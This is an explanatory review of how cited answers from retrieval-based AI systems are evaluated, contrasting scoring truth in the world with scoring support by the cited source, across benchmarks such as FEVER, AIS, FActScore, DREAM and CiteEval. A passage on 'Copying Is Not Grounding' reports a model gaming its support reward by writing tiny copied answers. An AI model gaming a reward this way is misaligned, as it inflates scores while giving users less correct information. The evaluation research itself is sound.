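# Testing Cited Claims Against Their Evidence Rather Than Against the World

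## What can be asked of a claim that carries a citation

Many AI systems answer a question by first searching the web or a private collection for relevant documents. A language model then reads them and writes an answer with a link or a numbered reference beside each sentence or group of sentences. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its most widely read product is probably Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that, by Google's count, they reach more than 2 billion people. "Deep research" systems produce longer answers by dividing the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source systems in which one model searches and condenses pages, another writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator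 assembles the notes into a report.

Citations let a reader check an answer, but few readers check many of them, so researchers try to measure how often the cited sources support the claims. They now mostly use language models for this, mainly because there are so many claims to check. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 queries over 40 days in spring 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 separate statements. Training adds to the volume, because a developer who wants to reward good citations needs a verdict on every answer the model produces in training. The checkers also make mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six language models labeled 1,248 decisions about citations. They disagreed on 378, which a person had to settle.

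### Terms

A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. One sentence can contain several claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tests how models describe neighbourhoods from supplied data. It counts three claims in "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", and any of them could fail while the others pass. The *cited passage* is the text shown as the source of a claim.

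A passage *supports* a claim when it gives sufficient grounds for the claim as worded. Being on the right topic is not enough. Leung and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series a finite sum of terms and links to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

The *judge* is the person, simple program or language model that decides whether a claim passes. *Outside knowledge* is any information the judge has about the subject, true or false, that is not in the cited passage. For a language model, that means what it learned in training. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems that write cited answers and to compare the judges that grade those answers.

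An evaluator can ask whether a claim is true, whether the cited passage supports it, and whether the claim is worded more strongly than the passage justifies.

### Truth and support

Whether a claim is true can't be inferred from whether the cited passage supports it, or the reverse, because truth depends on the world and not on the passage. Claims about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, can show all four combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported.

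| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claim: "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | The page names Canberra as the capital. | The page gives only Canberra's population. |
| False claim: "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | The page wrongly names Sydney as the capital. | The page gives only Sydney's population. |

A judge that checks only truth passes the whole top row, including the claim whose citation is useless, and one that checks only support passes the left-hand column, including the claim about Sydney.

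The right-hand column also covers both claims the reference doesn't address and claims it contradicts. A page with Sydney's population doesn't mention the capital, whereas a page that names Canberra as the capital contradicts the claim about Sydney. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write R ⊨ c when a reference text R provides sufficient evidence for a claim c. R ⊭ c (no sufficient evidence) is a weaker condition than R ⊨ ¬c (contradiction). A rule based on support flags an answer if any of its claims has R ⊭ c. A rule based on truth flags it only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if some specific claim is false. The two rules disagree about an answer that gets the main point right and adds a true detail missing from the reference, which is the top right cell of the table.

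Real answers also fall into the other cells. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times article, describes how Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's overview ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the win. The claim was false, but the blog post supported it. The article also describes a user who asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of his induction, contradicting the accurate source it linked to, the organisation's own website, which lists Ma as an inductee.

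The frequency of each combination can only be estimated. The company Oumi ran the test behind that article, and *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes it. Oumi searched Google with questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of factual questions with reference answers. One language model judged whether each AI Overview answered the question correctly, and a different one judged whether the cited text supported each claim. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one claim that the sources did not support.

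These figures do not correspond exactly to the four cells, because Oumi judged correctness once per answer and support once per claim. An overview counted as correct could still contain a false aside. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. Wrong reference answers would distort the count of correct overviews but not the overall share of supported claims, which was 67%. The objection about what people search for applies to both figures.

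Truth and support are logically independent but related in practice. In Oumi's data, the cited text supported about two thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. Truth and support can still move in opposite directions. Oumi compared overviews for the same 158 questions from late 2025 and from early 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Tracking only accuracy or only citations would have missed one of these changes.

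### Strength

Suppose a cited passage reads, "The treatment may help people with migraine." An answer that cites it for the claim that the treatment may help them is making a *licensed claim*, which is worded no more strongly than the passage allows. If the answer instead says that the treatment will help them, it is making a *stronger claim*, even though it has changed only the degree of certainty.

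Here too, whether the passage supports the claim does not depend on whether the claim is true. If a later, larger trial showed that the treatment works for everyone who takes it, "will help" would be true, but the earlier passage would still not support it.

The definition of support already covers this case, since a passage has to support the claim *as worded*. Asking about strength separately is still useful because many evaluations ask for a yes or a no, and a judge that sees the right treatment and the right disease can easily answer yes. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in search-based models, criticises earlier benchmarks because a two-way label cannot show when a claim that exists in the source has lost a critical qualifier in the answer. The study grades fidelity on five levels instead.

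### What each failure calls for

These distinctions matter most to someone fixing a faulty answer. If the cited page wrongly names Sydney as the capital, the citation matches the claim, so the source needs to change, and the claim will then change too. If the claim that Canberra is the capital cites only a population figure, the claim can stay, but it needs a citation to a page that names the capital. If the cited passage uses "may" where the claim uses "will", the source and citation can stay, but the claim's wording needs to change.

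Repairing the citation for a claim that is both false and unsupported can leave the reader worse off. Suppose a report says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and cites a page about Sydney's population. A program that checks only for support might look for a better citation and find a page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital. The false claim would then pass the support check, and a reader who followed the citation would find it confirmed.

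There is some evidence that these faults occur separately at scale. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cite are on average more credible than the other results on the first page, but the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims. In 4.1% of cases the page contradicted the claim or conflicted with it, and in 7.0% the retrieved text did not address it. The 7.0% figure may be slightly high because the retrieved text was not always the complete page. The credibility of a source was largely independent of the claim's fidelity to it, so better sources alone would probably leave most of that 11% unsupported.

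Hirsch and colleagues show the same thing from the developer's side. They measured citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support, in three deep research systems and sorted the errors by kind. Two scored badly, MS-Agent at 28.5% and TrajectoryKit at 7.1%. Hallucinations, meaning content that nothing in the model's input supported, made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors but only about 11% of MS-Agent's. Most of MS-Agent's errors were citation faults, such as references to a model's internal notes instead of a web page. A developer could not tell from recall alone which of these problems to work on.

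For the third system, Nvidia's AI-Q, they tried two repairs that the diagnosis suggested. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70% and barely changed the reports' quality score. The standard errors were three to four points on 50 queries, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but matching the repair to the fault still seems sound.

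A loosely named measure can mislead readers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as writers of cited reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but "factual accuracy" ranged from 39% to 77%. "Factual accuracy" here means that the cited page supports the claim. The judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain. A reader who took the name literally would conclude that up to 61% of the claims were false, which the test does not show.

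Valjakka and colleagues measured the errors that result when a benchmark is meant to test whether answers are true but its judge tests whether a reference supports them. People labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and language models then labelled the same answers under different instructions. Told to check answers against a short reference, GPT-5.4 marked as hallucinated 144 of the 300 answers from one model that the human annotator had accepted as correct. With instructions that separated missing information from false information, that number fell to 40, but GPT-5.4 also missed 17 bad answers, up from none. The study's references are brief dataset answers, not cited pages, so the size of the effect may differ for cited reports, though the confusion between unsupported and false claims is the same.

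A developer who trains a model on such a score passes the confusion on to the model. Leung and colleagues point out that the judge is the reward in this kind of training, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge passes. Their eight judges often had similar overall accuracy but erred in different directions. Some were too lenient, which rewards bad citations, and others were too strict, which punishes good ones. Among the six models that supplied the initial labels, most disagreements concerned relevance, and these arose most often when a source was on the right topic but factually wrong, which means the judges were mixing up two of the questions they had been asked to keep apart.

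A score that measures only support can mislead a developer who reads it as a measure of quality. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the share of supported sentences as its reward. On a set of questions that call for long answers, the score rose from 87.1% to 98.9% because the model learned to write very little and copy much of it from the sources. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of text copied word for word rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Correctness, measured by exact matches with reference answers, fell from 45.5 to 27.6, though some of that drop probably reflects length, since a 14-word answer has less room for the expected facts.

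Researchers disagree about what a benchmark of cited answers should measure. One position is to score whether claims are true, because a false claim misleads its reader whatever the citation. Another is to score whether the cited source supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) does this by testing whether a hearer would accept "According to P, s" for a passage P and a statement s. A third is to hold the passage fixed and check that a judge scores a claim the passage supports above a stronger one. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ForceBench, a benchmark with this design. The positions differ on whether judges can set aside what they know, whether anyone can decide what a passage supports without outside knowledge, and how much a test of one fixed citation misses.

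## The case for scoring truth in the world

People act on the answers they read. A driver who reads that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles will pay for oil changes that a modern car doesn't need, whether or not the claim has a citation. Anyone concerned mainly with this harm will want a benchmark of cited answers to count false claims, and will care about citations only to the extent that they help prevent such claims.

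Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to long research reports in *DeepFact*. They object that checking a claim against its cited source confuses "supported by a text" with "supported by scientific consensus". The source may be out of date or disputed, or the report's writer may have picked it over many others that disagree with it.

Citation checks also miss every claim that has no citation, because they start from a list of claims and links. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies by Perplexity AI, a search-based answering service. Only 37.6% of the sentences that Wikipedia did not support had a citation, so a citation check would have skipped the rest. The figure for supported sentences was almost the same, 36.0%, so having a citation was almost no indication that a sentence was right. That was an early product, but the gap persists. *DREAM*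 (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source research systems and found that two of them rarely tied a claim to any source.

An evaluator can at least report how many claims lack a citation. *ResearcherBench* (2025) does this with a "groundedness" score, separate from its score for the accuracy of existing citations. Readers can tell from a low groundedness score that many claims are uncited, but not which of those claims are false.

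### What these benchmarks compare a claim with

A program cannot compare a claim with the world directly, so factual-truth benchmarks use some text in the world's place.

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with true and false reference answers and a source for them. People used these references to judge whether the models' answers were literally true, so a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counted as false. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully.

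Min and colleagues used Wikipedia. They split each biography into single claims, which they call *atomic facts*, and scored an answer y against a knowledge source C:

score(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

ChatGPT averaged 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. Min and colleagues thought the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that its readers trust, and they did not claim to measure truth in general.

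SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), also splits an answer into atomic facts but looks each one up on Google. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that this suits questions that need the most current information. The choice of reference affects the verdicts somewhat. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia search instead of Google. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. "Unsupported" verdicts therefore seem to depend more on the source searched than "supported" verdicts do.

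In a sense, these benchmarks also test whether a text supports a claim. The main difference from a citation check is that the evaluator, rather than the system under test, picks the text, and usually picks something much longer than one page. This is an advantage because a system can choose poor evidence for its own claims, and checking them against a large independent source will often reveal the mistake.

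The best-known benchmark of this kind in 2026 is probably AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how a program drafts questions from authoritative, up-to-date sources and rewrites or drops the ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without search or documents, under an instruction to abstain when unsure. A second model then compares each answer with the reference. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the two main measures are:

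net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The current version dates from October 2026 and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 tops the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of those it didn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and the highest accuracy was 39%, on a set that still contained easier questions.

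AA-Omniscience involves no citations, so it measures what a model knows, not how good its cited reports are. Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Bench contains 944 sentences from 20 reports, each labeled for whether the wider scientific literature supports it, regardless of what the report cites. Excluding errors the team planted, 27.0% of the test sentences lacked support. The team sampled important and risky claims, so the share is probably lower across whole reports.

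Checking claims this way is difficult and expensive. SAFE matched only 55.9% of the labels when running on GPT-4.1. The team's own checker, which reads documents in full, matched 83.4% with the same model and 87.2% with GPT-5. The team's checker cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, and a single report can contain hundreds of claims.

### The corruption study in DREAM

Ben Avraham and colleagues directly tested whether a citation check detects well-cited falsehoods. They used FACT ("Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness"), the citation metric from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks written by experts. A language model lists the statements in a report with the web addresses they cite and merges duplicates. A program then fetches each page, and a judge decides whether it supports the statement. *Citation accuracy* measures how often the judge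 finds support, and *effective citations* is the average number of supported statements per task. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the highest citation accuracy, 94%, but fewer than ten effective citations per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 81% and 111.

DREAM's own factuality metric ignores the report's citations. A language model picks out the 30 most important factual claims and writes search queries that leave out the claimed answer. For a claim that inflation dropped to 2%, it might search for the current inflation rate. It then collects passages for and against the claim, and a judge labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is:

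(supported + ½ × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

For the study, the team put together 15 pairs of claims by hand. Each pair has a correct claim with a page that supports it, and an incorrect claim with a page that supports that one. Five of the pairs, slightly shortened, are:

| Topic | Correct claim | Incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| Engine oil | Modern cars on synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes. | Drivers must change engine oil every 3,000 miles. |
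| Homeopathy | It has no medicinal effect beyond placebo. | It is clinically effective beyond placebo. |
| Shape of the Earth | The Earth is a slightly flattened sphere. | The Earth is a stationary plane with an ice wall around it. |
| Cryptocurrency | Illicit activity is under 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume. | About 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. |
| Electric cars | Their lifetime emissions are lower than those of comparable petrol cars. | Their widespread adoption may increase emissions, because of battery materials. |

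The team then made batches of 15 claims, one from each pair, and raised the share of false claims from 0% to 100%. Both metrics received the claims and their citations directly rather than extracting them from a report. FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in a straight line as the share of false claims rose.

The study is very small, so swapping a single claim changes the true share of correct claims in a batch by almost seven percentage points. None of the claims came from a real report. FACT's score was also almost certain to stay flat, because the team had selected pages that would pass a citation check. The result illustrates that a false claim can pass such a check, which follows from the definition of support, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real reports.

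The fall in DREAM's score is more informative, since an automatic checker could have failed to tell the claims apart. But most of the false claims are famous myths, which many web pages refute and which a language model's training data will have included. The score may not fall in the same straight line for obscure technical claims, and the study doesn't separate what the judge found by searching from what it had already learned in training.

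Some of the pairs are also less clear-cut than the flat-Earth one. The electric-car claim is only that emissions "may" rise. The 46% figure comes from a 2019 study of bitcoin, while its correct partner is about the volume of all cryptocurrency transactions in more recent data. Another "incorrect" claim is that climate forecasts have fundamental uncertainties and that warming may be less catastrophic than models predict. Its partner is about whether human activity causes the warming, so both could be true.

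### What the reference has to be

Truth scoring needs a reference that is correct, current and agreed, and each of these is hard to get.

Even reference answers to simple questions contain some errors. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher a true and a false answer to each of 100 of their questions and asked which was true. The researcher disagreed with them on 7, though they suspected that some of those were the researcher's mistakes. Expert subjects are much harder. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Most of these were real sentences that the team had altered to introduce an error, so the figure mainly shows how easily experts miss errors, not how often they are wrong about ordinary claims.

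To fix this, the team allowed the benchmark's labels to change. When a checking program disagrees with a label, it submits evidence, and an expert decides whether to revise the label before anyone computes a score. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The process took more than 400 hours of expert work, and each score now applies to only one version of the benchmark.

Keeping a reference current is a separate problem. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 fast-moving subjects and produced three reports on each, with information up to December 2025, January 2025 and January 2024. They scored the reports with checklists of key facts from a fresh web search. The average score was 79 for the December 2025 reports, 45 for the January 2025 reports and 22 for the January 2024 reports. DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score, which relies on a language model without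 search, was 50 for both of the newer sets and 45 for the oldest. This supports the case for truth scoring, since a reader of the January 2025 reports would have been badly out of date. But the checklists also expire quickly. The one on TikTok's legal status in the United States required a report to give 23 January 2026 as the current deadline for a sale, and to work out that about a month remained.

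Disputed facts have no agreed reference, and benchmarks deal with them in different ways. Min and colleagues avoided them by choosing biographies. Their score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact and that the source does not contradict itself, and biographies roughly meet both conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps both assumptions. AA-Omniscience removes questions without a single correct answer. DeepFact-Bench has a label for inconclusive claims, but its main results count them together with contradicted ones, so a report loses as much for taking a side in an open debate as for getting a settled fact wrong. These are reasonable choices for a benchmark, but many people turn to cited answers when a question is disputed.

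A claim can also be true but missing from the reference. Min and colleagues looked at 30 facts from Perplexity AI that their annotators had marked as unsupported. In 23.3% of these cases, nothing in Wikipedia directly contradicted the fact, and the annotators rejected it because the relevant pages did not mention it. One such fact was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. The annotators reasoned that Wikipedia would have mentioned such a fact if it were true, which is plausible for a film role but less so for a donation. In another case, Wikipedia was wrong.

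Searching the whole web is often not enough to verify a claim. On DeepFact-Bench, SAFE accepted only 40.6% of the claims that the benchmark labels as supported. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers of this type often label a claim "unsupported" when their search fails. DREAM instead leaves unverifiable claims out of the score. If a report has 15 supported claims, 5 contradicted ones and 10 that the judge cannot verify, DREAM scores it 75%, while a rule that counts missing evidence as failure scores it 50%. Neither score measures the share of true claims, which could be anywhere from 50% to 83% even if every other verdict is right.

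### The reply from the other side

Someone who prefers citation checks can accept every number in the corruption study. FACT is meant to check whether the cited page supports the claim, and Ben Avraham and colleagues grant that it "correctly identified that the false claims matched their sources". If FACT's score had fallen, it would have been a worse measure of support, because its judge would have been using outside knowledge to reject accurate citations. The flat score shows that a support score is not enough for a reader who wants to know what is true, but it is not evidence that FACT measures support badly.

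Truth benchmarks also rely on judgments of support. Huang and colleagues needed some hidden claims that they could be confident were right, so they chose narrow claims with citations and confirmed, first with a language model and then by hand, that the cited source supported each one.

A truth score doesn't measure how well a system cites its claims. Of the three open-source systems that Ben Avraham and colleagues tested, Smolagents Open Deep Research had the highest factuality score, 58 out of 100. Its score for citation integrity, which combines how many claims have a citation with how well the citations support them, was below 5. Someone who saw only the factuality score would pick this system even though its claims are nearly impossible to trace, which is one reason the team reports both scores.

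Other criticisms of FACT as a measure of support are better. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that FACT's judge considers one citation at a time, so a claim that combines several sources can fail against each of them even when together they support it. Redundant citations can also raise a report's count of effective citations without making it more informative. The successor benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, has replaced FACT with a measure of whether a report finds the relevant facts. But an evaluator could fix the first problem without knowing whether the claim is true, by showing the judge all the cited pages together.

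## The case for scoring support by the cited source

A reader who follows a citation expects the cited page to support the claim. A support test measures how often it does. Its defenders think the judge should compare the claim with the cited passage without judging whether either is true. The judge then needs no reference work, expert panel or new web search, which avoids most of the problems that truth scoring has with references.

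### FEVER and the rule against outside knowledge

The idea is older than chatbots that cite the web. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of 185,445 claims for training and testing fact-checking programs. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating them or making them more specific. Other annotators, who did not know which sentence a claim came from, labelled it *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough info*, and recorded the sentences that justified either of the first two labels.

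The guideline told annotators to ask what they would have reason to believe "given only the selected sentences". For the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, Thorne and colleagues preferred the label "not enough info" rather than "refuted", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use outside knowledge. A sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship would be enough to refute the claim.

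Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team also checked 227 examples itself and found that 91.2% were right. In most of the faulty examples, the label was correct but the recorded sentences did not justify it. Annotators may have filled gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge, despite the rule.

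A citation test checks only whether the cited passage is enough evidence for the claim. FEVER comes close, but its annotators could look through Wikipedia for evidence, and they used the label "not enough info" when nothing there would settle the claim.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues gave this question a formal definition, which they call *Attributable to Identified Sources*, or AIS. In the simplest case, a system produces a statement s at a time t. It also provides P, one or more parts of a larger collection, such as paragraphs from Wikipedia. The statement has to stand alone, which means that a reader can interpret it once they know the time. Then:

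A statement s made at time t is attributable to a source P if and only if a generic hearer, interpreting s as of time t, would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

The time matters for statements such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". A passage that gives the date of his death, 29 November 2001, supports that statement in December 2021 but not in 2010. The generic hearer is an idealisation. Real annotators differ in background and expertise, and Rashkin and colleagues accept that annotators will disagree on some verdicts.

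Most sentences in an answer depend on context, so the full definition also takes the preceding conversation into account. In the paper's main example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The evaluator first restates this reply as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", a paraphrase that linguists call an *explicature*. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, the sentence fails without being checked for support.

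The cited passage is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, but not his age. The hearer has to subtract 1943 from 1968, notice that his birthday had already passed by November, and take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's. The statement still counts as attributable, so support includes simple inferences, some of which need a little background knowledge.

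The definition does not require P to be correct, so Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog-eating win is attributable to his blog post.

### How people applied it

Rashkin and colleagues had nine trained annotators apply the definition in two stages. Five of them judged each example. In the first stage, an annotator saw the system's text and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decided whether the text was interpretable. The team hid the source because they had found that annotators judged vague wording more strictly without it. In the second stage, the annotator saw the source and decided, yes or no, whether it fully supported all the information in the text.

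The table shows how well the annotators agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

| Type of text | Is it interpretable? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Chat based on Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Pairs of annotators gave the same answer on support 88% to 92% of the time. They agreed less with two of the paper's authors, who labelled 50 examples from each of two tasks. Alpha for support was 0.61 on news summaries and 0.54 on conversational answers. Many disagreements on the conversational answers were about names. An answer might mention John Mayer where the document had only "Mayer", and the authors were less willing than the annotators to assume that this was the same person.

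The scores also changed as expected when the team varied what a model was given. About 87% of a model's interpretable answers were attributable to the passage when it had the passage while answering, compared with 22% to 25% when it had only the conversation.

Some answers written by people also failed. One describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The passage names the musical but not the year, so the answer is true but not fully attributable.

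### Why leave truth out

Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgments about whether a statement is factual. They see checking a statement against a known source as necessary but not sufficient for good generated text. They instruct annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which they call "clearly important" but leave to a separate task. A system could also choose trustworthy sources in the first place.

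Scoring support by the cited source splits the question of truth into two parts, whether the passage supports the claim and whether the passage is correct. If both hold, the claim is very likely correct too. Someone with no training in the subject can often judge support by reading closely, but judging whether the passage is correct takes knowledge of the field, the publisher and how quickly the facts change. The agreement figures fit this argument to some extent, since people without special expertise mostly agreed about support, while DeepFact's specialists at first misjudged many of the hidden claims. The comparison is loose because one result measures agreement and the other accuracy, and because claims in research reports are much harder to judge than short answers about musicians.

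The second task is the weak point, because ratings of source quality usually apply to a site or a page, while errors occur in single sentences. A reputable page can contain one outdated figure, and a claim that repeats it would score well on both support and source quality. To catch the error, someone has to check that sentence against other evidence, which again raises the problem of finding a correct and current reference. If nobody does the second task, the well-cited myths in DREAM's corruption study go unnoticed.

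### Supposing that the evidence is true

Under FEVER's guideline, annotators decide whether the selected sentences give a strong reason to believe the claim. This is awkward when an annotator knows the passage is wrong, because they could honestly answer no.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, avoid this problem by defining support conditionally. A set of sentences S supports a claim if, "supposing the contents of S were true", S would give more reason to believe the claim. The annotator doesn't have to trust the passage, only to work out what would follow if it were true. An annotator who knows that Sydney is not the capital of Australia can still say that a page calling Sydney the capital supports the claim that it is.

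Each annotator picks up to three sentences from the source and scores the claim from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Under the instructions, annotators may not use prior knowledge about the claim, so even one who knows that London is in England may not count that detail as supported unless the selected sentences state it.

Three of the authors scored 160 claims this way, with two people scoring each claim, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.54. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the same claims. Adding its scores raised alpha to 0.65, so the model was about as consistent with the people as they were with each other. The team used it to score nearly 100,000 claims from the main text of Wikipedia articles about people. In the part of the data they analysed, the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims.

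That figure is not an error rate for Wikipedia, because many articles rely on books and paywalled pages, which the team could not check. It still matters for truth scoring, because benchmarks such as FActScore use Wikipedia as their reference, and readers often can't trace Wikipedia's statements to an accessible source. The study was designed to measure Wikipedia, not to test the instruction, so it leaves open how well a judge can suppose a claim it would otherwise rate as false.

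### Automatic support scores

ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), handed the judgment to a program. It uses a model trained for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes the two main scores. *Citation recall* measures whether the cited documents together support everything in the output. *Citation precision* measures whether each individual citation supports its statement. A combined score, F1, is high only when both are high:

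F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program's verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It did worst at spotting irrelevant citations. About a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were relevant. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* attributes these errors to the inference model's inability to detect partial support.

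That model comes from *TRUE* (2022), whose benchmark reduces FEVER's three labels to two by grouping "refuted" with "not enough info". This is harmless for a yes-or-no support score, since the claim fails either way. But someone repairing an answer would want to know whether the source contradicted the claim or lacked the information to judge it.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, went back to three labels. Their judge compares an answer with its reference and labels it *attributable*, *contradictory* or, if the reference has too little information to confirm it, *extrapolatory*. They tested judges on 242 examples from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. GPT-4 labeled about 85% correctly, but its F1 score on contradictions was only 45 out of 100.

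About 31% of GPT-4's errors came from missing fine detail, though this share is rough because there were only about 36 errors in total. In one, the answer was that ketchup had been thought to treat indigestion and diarrhoea, but the reference made that claim about tomatoes. In another case, GPT-4 accepted an average salary of $131,930 although the reference gave $132,147, which Yue and colleagues attributed to poor handling of numbers. They also suspect that GPT-4 made some errors because it relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

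*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines data from seven earlier datasets under two labels, "attributable" and "not attributable". Even after training on this data, GPT-3.5 reached an average F1 of only about 80%. The team examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made when reasoning step by step, and over 66% came from overlooking details or failing to draw simple inferences. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current judges.

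A better judge would be just as prone to a further 26.8% of the errors, because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model was given only the extracts they had copied from it. A model could judge its extract correctly and still be marked wrong because the label depended on text outside the extract. To measure support by a cited passage, an evaluator has to give the annotators and the model the same passage.

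### Judging a citation against the sources not cited

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) accept that support matters but think it is a poor proxy for citation quality. Their example is an answer about Newton's first law that cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script may support the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. Even if the system had also retrieved the physics book, a support test would still give the script full marks. Conversely, a citation that supports only half a sentence gets the lowest precision score even when it is the best source available and would help a reader.

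CiteEval therefore shows the judge the question, the whole answer and every passage the system retrieved. The judge first sets aside sentences that need no citation, such as one that repeats the question. For the others, it proposes edits, such as deleting a misleading citation or adding missing evidence, then rates the original citations from 1 to 5. Human annotators followed the same steps on 1,200 answers and agreed well on the ratings, with an alpha of 0.77.

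On individual statements, CiteEval's automatic score correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, compared with about 0.42 for the ALCE-style scores and about 0.46 for those based on the three labels of Yue and colleagues. This comparison favours CiteEval because the human raters followed its guidelines, which take points off for redundant citations and weak sources, and a support score isn't meant to detect either. Part of the gap also seems to come from the judging model. The ALCE-style scores used an older inference model, while another measure of support that ran on GPT-4o, as CiteEval did, reached 0.61.

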